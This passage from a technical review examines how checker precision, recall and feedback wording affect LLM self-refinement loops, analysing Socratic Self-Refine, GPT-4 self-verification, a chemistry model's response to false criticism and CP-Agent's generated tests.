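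The limits of detection scores are clearer with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and LLaMA 70B, where recall and false alarms hardly differed between the two checker styles, yet the question-based checker raised accuracy by about three points more. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, recall more than doubled and about 77% of the extra flags were right, but accuracy rose by only 1.3 points more, a difference that could be chance. The model apparently repaired few of the additional errors.

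In the TikZ study, the checker with the best standalone score helped least. Reux and colleagues compared three versions of Gemini as a checker for Qwen's edits, using F1 to measure how well each recognised perfect edits, not flawed ones. The version that saw only the images had the highest F1, at 0.78, and added 11 perfect edits out of 100. The versions that saw the code, alone or with the images, had F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.77 and added 16 or 17. Comments based on the code were probably easier to turn into a code change.

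Wang and colleagues also ran a refine loop with two checkers of nearly equal precision, 46% and 45%, again apparently measured on accepted answers. Their own checker named the error, located it and supplied a corrected statement, while the other, LeanScorer, reported only that the statement was wrong. Over three rounds, the number of problems out of 100 with at least one correct formalization rose from 42 to 49 with the detailed checker and from 42 to 44 with LeanScorer. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the quality of the feedback, but some of it may come from the number of flags. Despite the similar precision, their checker sent back 47 problems in the first round and LeanScorer sent back 23 or 33 (the paper gives both figures).

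High standalone scores do sometimes go with good results in the loop. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), the method whose checker had the highest F1 also reached the highest final accuracy. But that method also rewrote answers differently from the other methods, so we can't tell how much the better detection contributed.

A checker's comments can matter even when the checker doesn't decide which answers to revise. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris et al., 2026) had a model revise every answer and varied the size of the critic, the model that wrote the comments. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, the score varied by 3.9 points across critics from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the size of the model that did the revising moved the score by 13.4 points. Even the smallest critic raised the score by about 8 points compared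 with revising without comments. In one scheduling example, that critic found one of two mistakes and the largest critic found both. Because every answer was revised anyway, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms that trigger revision, but it suggests that a critic can miss many problems and still be useful to a capable reviser.

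## Whole-answer judging against step-level checking on logic puzzles and math

Shi and colleagues built a refine loop, Socratic Self-Refine, that checks each step of an answer separately. Their step checker was worse than an ordinary judge at ranking answers but caught more of the wrong ones, and loops that used it usually ended with higher accuracy. They attribute the higher accuracy mainly to the checker's higher recall. Some of their results fit that explanation, but others suggest that the step checker helped for different reasons.

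### How Socratic Self-Refine works

The model first writes an answer with its reasoning. A round of step checking then has five parts.

1. The model splits its reasoning into sub-questions, each paired with the sub-answer from the reasoning.
2. It answers every sub-question again several times (five in the published example). It sees the original problem and the earlier sub-answers, which it takes as correct.
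3. It compares each original sub-answer with the new ones and gives a confidence score from 0 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).
4. The step with the lowest score becomes the suspect, and the most common of its new answers becomes the replacement.
5. The model sees its old reasoning followed by a note that begins with "Wait", names the suspect step and proposes the replacement. It then solves the whole problem again.

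Because the model takes earlier steps as correct, one mistake shouldn't make every later step look wrong. If a solution computes 7 × 8 as 54 and then doubles it to 108, only the multiplication should get a low score. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call the 108 an "accumulation error", a valid step based on a wrong one. They also showed the checker only the earlier steps that the current step depends on, which raised the accuracy of error identification in math solutions by 6 to 16 percentage points.

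SSR has three versions, and each ran for three rounds. The *linear* version checks the steps in every round. The *adaptive* version starts with a judge that scores the whole answer. If the score is below full marks, the model revises using the judge's comment; otherwise, the step check runs. The third version adds a plan check to the adaptive one. Before the first round, the model assesses its overall approach and revises it once if it seems inadequate.

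As printed, none of the versions can accept an answer. The algorithm picks the lowest-scoring step even when every step scores 5, and the model then receives a note to reconsider that step, presumably with a replacement identical to the original. In the linear version, every correct answer therefore gets some criticism in every round.

### The judging test

Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of checker by having GPT-5-mini assess its own answers. They used 3,000 answers to problems from each of two years of AIME, an American math competition with 30 problems a year, and 1,000 answers to each of two kinds of logic puzzle, Zebra puzzles and mini-Sudoku. In a Zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what each person owns. Mini-Sudoku is Sudoku on a 4×4 grid.

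Wrong answers counted as positives. The judge gave its usual score. The step checker made a single pass, and Shi and colleagues combined its step scores into one number by taking either the lowest score or a type of average.

The step checker generally had a lower AUROC than the whole-answer judge, which Shi and colleagues found somewhat unexpected, but its recall was much higher, most clearly on Zebra puzzles and Mini-Sudoku. They show these results in radar charts without printed values, so the exact gap and the precision of the extra flags are unclear. They measured precision and recall at each checker's own best cut-off. If the step checker's cut-off made it flag errors more readily, that would account for part of the recall gap.

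Their explanation for the adaptive loop's success has three parts. The judge is usually right when it flags an error, but it misses many. The step checker catches many of those, though some of its feedback is unreliable. This bad feedback does little harm because the model can withstand it when revising.

### Why step checks catch more errors but rank answers worse

Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Suppose a checker flags an answer whenever any of its T steps fails, each correct step has a probability φ of failing by mistake, and the checks are independent. The false-alarm rate for whole answers is then

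f = 1 − (1 − φ)^T.

If a wrong answer contains one wrong step, which the checker catches with probability c, recall is

r = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − φ)^(T−1).

The table uses φ = 5% and c = 60%.

| Number of steps | Recall | False-alarm rate | AUROC from verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 67% | 23% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 75% | 40% | 0.67 |

More steps raise recall and lower AUROC without making the checker any better at spotting the wrong step. All the extra recall comes from flags on correct steps in answers that are wrong elsewhere. Such a flag counts as a caught error in a judging test, but in a refine loop it points the model to the wrong place.

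Shi and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 3 to 10. On AIME 2025, the version with a plan check did best with 6 or 7 steps and worse with 10. The linear version's results fluctuated without a clear trend, so the best number of steps remains uncertain.

Correct answers with faulty reasoning also cause apparent false alarms. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students grade solutions to 146 olympiad-style problems by two open reasoning models. The models got 117 final answers right, but only 58 of those came with sound reasoning. A perfect step checker would flag all 29 wrong answers and 59 of the 117 correct ones. Measured against final answers, its false-alarm rate would be 50% and its precision 33%.

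The effect is probably smaller for SSR, which compares values instead of checking rigour, so a lucky guess with the right value would usually pass. But when a checker does flag faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, revision can make the answer wrong without fixing the reasoning. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes this happening to some answers with VeriCoT, another method that verifies reasoning steps.

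Guo and colleagues also tested how much splitting a solution improves error detection. They compared four checkers on 204 problems, including proofs, and counted solutions with flawed reasoning as positives. Two of the checkers had a checklist of error types, such as guessing and circular reasoning. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Checking model | Whole-answer judge | Judge with checklist | Step checks | Step checks with checklist |
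|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

Splitting alone helped three models and slightly hurt Gemini. For every model except o1-mini, giving the whole-answer judge a checklist helped more than splitting the solution. A judge with a generic prompt is therefore a weak baseline, and SSR's judge used such a prompt, which told it to look for "any mistakes or inaccurate information".

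*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that specialised checks did better. A single general judge agreed poorly with human graders on 80 examples, while a set of judges that each looked for one kind of flaw reached an F1 of 0.93. The two setups differed in both the division of work and the judges' instructions, so this comparison can't separate the two effects either.

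### Accuracy in the loop

The table shows GPT-5-mini's accuracy (%) after the last round, averaged over ten runs. MATH Level 5 is a set of 681 competition problems. In Debate, two copies of the model answer separately, then revise after seeing each other's answers. Debate uses no judge or step checks.

| Benchmark | No refinement | Self-Refine | SSR, linear | SSR, adaptive | SSR with plan check | Debate |
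|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Sudoku | 42.4 | 63.6 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 90.4 |
| Zebra puzzles | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.7 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 68.7 | 69.7 | 63.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH Level 5 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 92.2 | 90.6 |

On Mini-Sudoku, step checking alone brought nearly all the improvement over Self-Refine. On AIME 2025, the linear version led Self-Refine by only 2 points, which could easily be chance because scores varied by around 5 points between runs. The adaptive version's lead of 6.7 points is more convincing. The Mini-Sudoku result fits the judging test, where the step checker's recall advantage was clearest on the puzzles.

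Debate beat every version of SSR on Zebra puzzles and came close on Mini-Sudoku, so a second full solution can apparently provide much of the benefit of step checking on these puzzles. On AIME, however, Debate did no better than Self-Refine, and SSR's adaptive version beat both.

The benefit of step checking mostly disappeared with the weaker GPT-4.1-nano.

| Benchmark | No refinement | Self-Refine | SSR, linear | SSR, adaptive | SSR with plan check | Debate |
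|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Sudoku | 47.4 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 51.5 | 47.7 | 60.8 |
| Zebra puzzles | 55.2 | 53.5 | 54.6 | 54.3 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.0 | 28.0 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 27.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.0 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| MATH Level 5 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 77.1 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 79.3 |

Neither the linear nor the adaptive version of SSR improved on the first answers to Zebra puzzles, and the 1.7-point gain from the version with a plan check is within the noise. No version beat Self-Refine on Mini-Sudoku. But the linear version gained almost 6 points on AIME 2024, and all three versions avoided the 6-point loss that Self-Refine caused on MATH.

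On Humanity's Last Exam, SSR with a plan check raised GPT-5's accuracy from 30.3% to 35.6% on questions with numerical answers but lowered it from 25.4% to 23.1% on the rest. Self-Refine scored lower than SSR on both, at 33.9% and 18.1%. Shi and colleagues suggest that checking conceptual reasoning step by step can make the meaning drift. Majority votes are also less natural when sub-answers are phrases, because two correct answers may be worded differently.

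The prompts could have contributed too. Self-Refine's printed revision prompt specifies a "pure number only", which is a bad instruction when the answer isn't a number. SSR's revision prompt also repeats the original instruction to give a number. Shi and colleagues state that the math and logic prompts differed only in the role assigned to the model.

### Does higher recall explain the gains?

Recall usually matters because when the judge misses an error, the model leaves it alone. But in these experiments, Self-Refine ran for three rounds whatever score the judge gave, and SSR had no way to accept an answer. Both methods therefore sent every answer back for revision, and they differed in the comments the model received. Catching more errors can still help, since a specific objection is more useful than praise, but the one-round formula doesn't apply directly.

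Shi and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer appeared in at least one round. Subtracting last-round accuracy from that rate gives a rough estimate of how many problems the loop solved and then got wrong. The table shows this for Self-Refine and adaptive SSR, in percent of problems.

| Model and benchmark | Method | Right in some round | Right in last round | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
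| GPT-5-mini, Mini-Sudoku | Self-Refine | 83.3 | 63.6 | 19.7 |
| | Adaptive SSR | 98.1 | 96.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, AIME 2025 | Self-Refine | 56.7 | 53.7 | 3.0 |
| | Adaptive SSR | 66.0 | 60.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Zebra puzzles | Self-Refine | 77.0 | 75.3 | 1.8 |
| | Adaptive SSR | 89.0 | 87.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, Mini-Sudoku | Self-Refine | 65.7 | 53.6 | 12.1 |
| | Adaptive SSR | 74.2 | 51.5 | 22.7 |

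Gemini's results fit the recall explanation best. Its 12-point advantage with SSR came almost entirely from solving more puzzles, and both methods lost few correct answers. On AIME 2025, GPT-5-mini also solved more problems with SSR, though it lost slightly more correct answers.

On Mini-Sudoku, more than half of SSR's 32.5-point lead with GPT-5-mini came from keeping correct answers. Self-Refine found a solution to 83% of the puzzles at some point, but its final answer was correct on only 64%. Higher recall can't explain that part of the lead, because those solutions had no errors left to catch. Self-Refine might have kept many of them if it had stopped when the judge gave full marks.

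The GPT-4.1-nano results also cast doubt on the claim that models withstand bad feedback. Shi and colleagues make this claim without measuring it, although other experiments have tested how models respond to false criticism. With SSR, GPT-4.1-nano reached a correct answer at some point on more Sudoku puzzles than it did with Self-Refine, but it then abandoned nearly twice as many correct answers, which cancelled the gain.

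Some of GPT-5-mini's Sudoku improvement, from 42.4% to 96.1%, may have come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Its starting score was below GPT-4.1-nano's 47.4%, although it was far better at Zebra puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved almost every Mini-Sudoku without refinement. The printed prompt asked for a "pure number", but the answer to a Sudoku is a grid, so GPT-5-mini may often have solved the puzzle and given the answer in the wrong form. Counting unreadable answers before and after revision would show how much of the improvement came from formatting.

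Besides detecting an error, SSR's feedback identifies a step and supplies a new answer, chosen with the help of five attempts. Accuracy depends heavily on how the model uses that feedback. In the main experiments, the model received its complete old reasoning and then solved the problem again. Shi and colleagues also tried cutting the reasoning off at the suspect step and continuing from there. With the same step-checking procedure, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 62.0% with the first method and 42.7% with the second, compared with 53.7% for Self-Refine.

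Step checking also takes more computation. For an answer with six steps and five new attempts at each, one linear round needs 38 calls to the model: one to split the answer, 30 to re-solve the steps, six to score them and one to revise. A Self-Refine round needs two. Many of SSR's calls are short, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in calls. Still, some of the extra accuracy could come from the extra attempts alone.

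A majority vote over five Self-Refine runs scored 93.8% on Mini-Sudoku, about the same as one linear SSR run, and 68.3% on AIME 2025, above any single SSR run. On Zebra puzzles, a vote over five plain answers scored 91.0%, also higher than one SSR run. When Shi and colleagues compared the methods at equal computation on AIME 2025, SSR with a plan check scored higher, so computation doesn't seem to fully explain the differences on that benchmark. They didn't report a similar comparison for the puzzles.

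A cleaner experiment would test detection alone. For both checkers, the loop would start from the same answers, revise only the flagged ones and give the model the same comment each time, such as "This answer is wrong." Replacing the judge's flags with the step checker's would show the value of better detection. To isolate recall, researchers could randomly remove some of the step checker's correct flags until its recall matched the judge's, and leave its false alarms in place. The drop in accuracy would show how much the higher recall had contributed. They could then add the location of the suspect step and the replacement answer, one at a time.

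### The highway-exit example

Shi and colleagues illustrate SSR with a MATH problem that GPT-4.1-nano answered. A highway has exits numbered from 1 to 50. Exit 41 is 100 km from exit 50, and neighbouring exits are at least 6 km apart. The task is to find the longest possible distance between exits 47 and 48. This is one of nine segments between exits 41 and 50, and it is longest when the other eight are 6 km each, which leaves 100 − 48 = 52 km.

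The model's first solution left out the segment between exits 46 and 47. It subtracted seven minimum lengths instead of eight and got 58 km.

Self-Refine detected that 58 km was too high but repaired the error incorrectly, changing the answer to 2600/53, or about 49 km. Its re-evaluation included 52, but the model then multiplied this by 100/106. The 106 probably came from adding the wrong answer to the eight minimum lengths (58 + 48), which exceeds the required total of 100. Scaling everything down is the wrong fix because it also makes the other segments shorter than the 6 km minimum.

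The SSR trace has six steps.

| Sub-question, shortened | Sub-answer | New answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many segments are there? | 9 | 9 three times, two unusable | 4 |
| How long are they in total at 6 km each? | 54 | 54 five times | 5 |
| How much distance is left over? | 46 | 46 five times | 5 |
| Which segments are they? | Correct list of nine | Same list five times | 4 |
| How long are the other segments in total? | 8 | 48 five times | 0 |
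| How long can the segment from 47 to 48 be? | 52 | 52 three times, 46 and 38 | 4 |

SSR flagged the "8", which is the number of other segments, while the sub-question asked for their total length, 48 km. The objection is correct, but it doesn't identify the missing segment that led to 58.

The last sub-answer in the trace is already 52, the correct answer, so the trace doesn't match the printed solution. Either the model corrected the answer while splitting up its reasoning, or the trace came from another solution. Either way, the answer was right before SSR flagged anything. By the judging test's definitions, the flag is a false alarm on a correct answer, and the answer survived revision.

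The revised solution also misinterprets the criticism. It reports having counted eight segments between exits 41 and 50, although the trace has nine. Its list of minimum-length segments again omits the one from 46 to 47. It still reaches 52 because it counts the seven listed segments as eight.

The scores look rough. The fourth step got a 4 although all five new answers agreed with it, and the last step also got a 4 when only three agreed.

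SSR could plausibly catch the original mistake. A faithful split would include a sub-question about the number of segments between exits 41 and 47, with the answer 5. New attempts at this sub-question would probably give 6, which would lead to 52. But the published trace doesn't contain this step.

### Why puzzles and math differ

A wrong step in a logic puzzle often conflicts with only a few clues. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) defines the verification cost of a false claim about a Zebra-type puzzle as the smallest number of clues that, together with the claim, make the puzzle impossible. If a clue places the nurse immediately to the left of the doctor, the claim that the doctor lives in the leftmost house has a verification cost of 1. A checker can reject that claim without solving the rest of the puzzle, while a judge reading the whole answer has to find the same conflict among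 many deductions. Some other false claims take several clues to refute, so checking a single step isn't always easy.

In a math problem, every step can be correct while the approach is wrong. Suppose a problem asks for the number of unordered pairs and the solution counts ordered ones. Re-solving the step "How many ordered pairs are there?" will confirm the sub-answer each time, since the mistake is in the sub-question. A judge that compares the answer with the original problem may notice the mistake. This may be why adding the judge and the plan check raised SSR's score on AIME 2025 from 55.7% to 62.0%, whereas the plan check didn't improve the score further on Mini-Sudoku.

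Math answers aren't generally harder to verify, though. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more on Sudoku, a logic task called 3SAT and both of their math benchmarks than on tests of factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, whereas checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it. Their experiments used whole-answer verdicts, so they don't show which tasks benefit most from checking each step.

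A model must also be able to carry out the checks. *Mind the Gap* (2024) tested self-improvement on 288 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. The models that improved raised their accuracy by 50% to 300% in relative terms, a larger gain than on math. Smaller models didn't improve, even though most models could improve their answers on grade-school math. The suggested reason is that training data contain many examples of people checking math but few of people checking Sudoku. GPT-4.1-nano's results look similar, since linear SSR helped it on AIME 2024 but not on Zebra puzzles.

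In *SymStep* (2026), the model solves a logic puzzle one deduction at a time, and a program checks each deduction before the model continues. The study compared this approach with others on 14 hard puzzles. Self-Refine, with one round of the model re-checking every clue, solved five. Another method, which had the model translate the whole puzzle into code for a solver, solved none. That method requires the model to translate every clue correctly on the first attempt, while step-by-step checking lets it correct a mistake before building on it.

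## What happens to a correct answer that is wrongly criticised

Most of the examples so far assumed that revision spoils 20% of wrongly flagged correct answers. Measured rates vary from about 1% to well over half, depending on the revising model, the wording of the feedback and the task.

### Three responses to a false alarm

Suppose the model correctly answers 11 to the distance problem, and the judge objects that no two whole numbers have a sum of 13 and a product of 24. That is true, but the problem doesn't require whole numbers. The model can respond in three ways.

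- It rejects the criticism and repeats 11.
- It rewrites the solution and reaches 11 again, for example by using the actual roots, (13 ± √73)/2.
- It gives in, goes back to the point (3, 8) and answers √73.

Only the third response counts as damage. The other two still use extra computation, and if the loop ends only when the judge accepts the answer, the judge may repeat the objection in the next round.

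The damage rate is the probability that the model abandons its correct answer multiplied by the probability that the replacement is wrong. On a yes/no question, the second probability is 1. On a programming contest problem, it can be lower, because many programs solve the same problem and the model may replace one correct program with another.

To measure d, researchers criticise answers they know are correct and count how many end up wrong. They also need a comparison in which the model reviews its answers without criticism, since a model changes some of its answers whenever it reviews them.

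### GPT-4 on puzzles and planning

An early warning about false alarms came from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores are now history. The tasks were:

- Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24
- graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours
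- Blocksworld, where the model plans how to restack blocks
- Mystery Blocksworld, the same planning task with the vocabulary disguised

In the self-checking loop, GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a conventional program checked the solutions and made no mistakes. The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 problems per task. The last column comes from a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts.

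| Task | No checking | Self-checking | Sound checker, says only "wrong" | Sound checker, names first error | Valid solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 21 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 96 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 15 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 97 |

GPT-4 had high recall on graph colouring, rejecting 93% of the wrong solutions, but it also rejected 96% of the valid ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Self-checking helped only on Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had its lowest false-alarm rate.

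Stechly and colleagues don't report damage and repair separately, so we can't calculate a break-even precision from their results, but the graph-colouring scores allow a rough estimate of the damage. If 16 of the first solutions were valid, GPT-4 would have rejected about 15 of them. Only 2 solutions were valid at the end, so the loop must have lost at least 14, or around 90% of the wrongly rejected ones. This damage built up over as many as 15 rounds, so the rate for a single round could be much lower. Recovery was also difficult because GPT-4 coloured only 16% of the graphs correctly in one attempt, which left it little chance of finding another valid colouring once it gave one up.

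GPT-4 often had no basis for its false criticism. Its comments on graph colouring cited edges that didn't exist, and in Game of 24 it sometimes rejected an expression after correctly calculating that it equalled 24.

With the sound checker, the content of the criticism made little difference on three of the four tasks. Listing every error instead of only the first lowered the scores slightly. On Blocksworld, the exception, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. Stechly and colleagues also removed the feedback and gave GPT-4 the original problem again until the checker accepted a solution. With up to 25 attempts, it solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems, 44% of the colouring problems and 14% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, more than with any kind of feedback over 15 rounds. They conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker.

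### A model told that every answer is wrong

A chemistry experiment in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* isolates the damage rate much better. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages to predict the main product of a chemical reaction, and tested it after each stage. The model learned from a larger model's explanations in stage 1, trained on its own correct answers in stage 2, and learned to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones in stage 3.

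After answering each of 5,000 test questions, the model received a follow-up message, regardless of whether its answer was right. The table gives the damage and repair rates in percent for stages 1, 2 and 3, and the break-even precision they imply, d/(u + d). In the last row, the model received no feedback and answered the original question again.

| Follow-up | Damage rate | Repair rate | Break-even precision |
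|---|---|---|---|
| "Your answer above is correct" | 2.5 / 1.9 / 2.6 | 0.9 / 1.0 / 1.7 | 74 / 66 / 60 |
| Neutral request to review | 5.7 / 3.2 / 3.6 | 1.3 / 1.1 / 1.8 | 81 / 74 / 67 |
| "There may be an issue" | 10.6 / 7.8 / 11.7 | 2.8 / 2.9 / 3.9 | 79 / 73 / 75 |
| An evaluator marked it wrong | 26.6 / 19.9 / 30.1 | 5.2 / 5.6 / 5.8 | 84 / 78 / 84 |
| "Your answer above is incorrect" | 31.0 / 21.5 / 32.3 | 6.3 / 6.0 / 6.4 | 83 / 78 / 83 |
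| None, fresh answer | 41.8 / 28.0 / 25.1 | 17.2 / 17.7 / 17.4 | 71 / 61 / 59 |

When told that it was wrong, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. A judge that sent this message would need a precision of about 80% just to avoid lowering accuracy. With a precision of 91%, as in the first example, it would gain about 3 correct answers per 100 flags at stage 3. (This assumes that the flagged answers have the same damage and repair rates as all the others.)

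The neutral request reduced damage to 3–6%, but it reduced repair almost as much. At stage 1, the break-even precision was nearly the same for the neutral message and the accusation, although their damage rates differed by a factor of five. A low damage rate is therefore not enough to make a reviser useful, since a model that ignores all criticism has a damage rate of zero but gains nothing from a perfect judge.

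At stage 3, asking the question afresh lost fewer correct answers than telling the model it was wrong, and it repaired nearly three times as many wrong ones. A loop using this model would therefore do better to discard a flagged answer and ask again. This agrees with the success of repeated guessing in the GPT-4 experiments.

Aneesh and colleagues argue that an ideal model would ignore the follow-up message, since it contains no information about the reaction. That is right for their experiment, where the message didn't depend on the answer. But in a loop with a precise judge, "your answer is incorrect" is usually true, so the model has good reason to reconsider. However, this model seldom found a better answer when it did.

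The model used phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" about four times as often after the accusation as after the neutral request, yet its accuracy fell. The stage 1 explanations may be partly responsible, because only 11% of them contained such a phrase, so the model had seen few examples of a useful revision. The conversation format also deleted the model's earlier reasoning and left only its final answer, which made it harder for the model to check the criticism against its original steps.

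Accuracy after the accusation was 3.7 points lower than after the neutral request at stage 1, and 9.2 points lower at stage 3. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that negative feedback became more harmful with training, but the damage and repair rates suggest that most of the increase came from the model's higher starting accuracy. Those rates were almost the same at both stages, while starting accuracy rose from 29% to 42%, so the model had more correct answers to lose and fewer errors to repair. Compared with the first answers, the accusation lowered accuracy by about 4.4 points at stage 1 and 9.7 at stage 3. Applying the stage 1 rates to the stage 3 starting accuracy accounts for 9.2 of those 9.7 points.

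The damage rate fell to 21.5% at stage 2 and rose again after the preference training. Aneesh and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of this change. They also gave the follow-ups only to the 8-billion-parameter model, although they had trained a much stronger 27-billion-parameter one.

### Revision without an accusation

In Zhang's experiments, the model reviewed its own answer without an outside checker, usually under an instruction to keep the answer unless it found a mistake. The damage rate measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after this review. The table shows selected rates in percent. Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

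| Model and task | Damage rate | Repair rate | Break-even precision | Wrong at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 1.4 | 20.7 | 6 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 5.4 | 35.0 | 13 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school math | 19.1 | 35.0 | 35 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, grade-school math | 4.2 | 48.1 | 8 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 3.3 | 40.1 | 8 | 33 |
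| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 3.4 | 26.5 | 11 | 36 |

The models revised every answer, so the precision equals the share of answers that were initially wrong. It exceeds the break-even precision in every row except Llama-3.1-70B's, and that model lost 1.1 points.

Most of these damage rates are close to the chemistry model's after a neutral request, but the break-even precisions are far lower because repair was much more successful. This is partly because BoolQ and Corr2Cause questions have only two possible answers, so a model that abandons a wrong answer is certain to be right. A chemistry model that abandons a wrong product still has to find the correct one among a huge number of possibilities.

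The selected cases look better than the full set. Revising everything lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models that Zhang tested on BoolQ. Devstral-2-123B had the largest drop, from 91.4% to 30.5%. It must have lost at least 66% of its correct answers, although many of the losses may just be unreadable replies. Its accuracy on grade-school math didn't change. A damage rate measured on one task, with one prompt and one way of reading the answer, can be a poor guide to the same model's behaviour elsewhere.

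Zhang also compared five revision instructions on BoolQ, using 11 models and the same initial answers each time. The neutral instruction was to change the answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pushed harder for keeping the answer, and two encouraged the model to change it if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Compared with the neutral instruction, encouraging change increased the number of correct answers made wrong by more than it increased the number of wrong answers corrected.

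### False alarms that caused no extra failures

CP-Agent, a system for solving programming-contest problems (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *CP-AGENT*), had a noisy checker, but its false alarms caused no observed harm. Contest problems come with a few public tests, and a program can pass these but still fail the hidden tests that decide whether it is correct. CP-Agent therefore generated up to 32 more test inputs per problem. To find the expected outputs, it wrote 16 slow but simple programs and kept an output only if at least 9 of them agreed.

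In a set of 117 programs by another model, all of which had passed the public tests, the generated tests flagged 40 of the 51 wrong programs (78% recall) and 19 of the 66 correct ones (a 29% false-alarm rate). Their precision was therefore 68%. If revision broke correct programs and fixed wrong ones at the same rates as the chemistry model did when told its answers were wrong, acting on flags with this precision would lower accuracy.

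Wang and colleagues then examined the 19 false alarms. They ran the full system once with the generated tests and once without them, starting from the same point each time.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Solved with and without the generated tests | 14 |
| Failed with and without the generated tests | 5 |
| Solved without the tests but failed with them | 0 |

Without a comparison run, the five failures would suggest a damage rate of 26%, but the system also failed on those problems when there was no false alarm. It is unclear why it failed despite having a correct program.

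The false alarms could do harm only in the 14 cases that the system solved without them. They did no harm in those cases, which is encouraging, but a true harm rate as high as 19% would still produce that result one time in twenty. Recovering from the false alarms took an average of 5.64 extra steps in the 14 cases.

Wang and colleagues credit the recovery to an extra validation step called the Hypothesis Prober. It lets the model write and run short programs to test a specific claim, such as whether a formula agrees with exhaustive search on small inputs. The model decides when to use it. The model can then treat a failed test as a claim to investigate and look for an actual counterexample before it changes the program.

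One example is the Codeforces problem "Sasha and the Apartment Purchase". The model's formula-based solution was correct but failed several generated tests. The model compared the formula with exhaustive search on small cases, then tried duplicates, edge cases and random inputs, and considered whether it had rounded in the wrong direction. After about a dozen steps it had found no real counterexample, so it kept the formula, and the hidden tests accepted the program. The published pseudocode doesn't allow for this submission, because it requires a program to pass the generated tests first.

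The explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the 19 cases without the Prober, so the model might have recovered in some of them just by rereading the problem. The Prober also accounts for about 70% of the system's total cost.

There is also no repair rate for the 40 wrong programs that the tests caught, so CP-Agent's break-even precision is unknown. If the extra damage really is zero, any repair is a gain, though it may not justify the cost. Adding the generated tests to a version of the system that already had the Prober raised the share of problems solved from 44.3% to 46.1%, or three more problems out of 167, and raised the cost per problem from 2.7 to 4.3 cents.

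### What lowers the damage rate

The wording of the criticism has the clearest effect. In the chemistry experiment, softer messages sharply reduced damage to the same initial answers, but they also reduced repair. How much the break-even precision improved depended on the training stage.

Giving the reviser evidence it can check for itself is a promising remedy. The results from CP-Agent, whose model could run its own program to test the objection, are consistent with this. Adding more material isn't enough, since seeing another model's work raised the damage rate in Reitich's programming test. An authoritative source can also mislead, as the outdated reference data in Polat and colleagues' checker did, and a model can't test a reference value without a second source.

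Giving the model permission to disagree might protect correct answers, but this is so far mostly untested. In the chemistry experiment, the neutral message explicitly allowed the model to keep its answer, while the accusation told it to work out where its reasoning went wrong. The neutral message did less damage, but it also didn't claim that the answer was wrong, so either difference could explain the result. One pipeline for olympiad problems lets the solver dispute the checker's report. A direct test would send the same objection with and without a sentence inviting the model to keep its answer if the objection is mistaken, and measure both damage and repair.

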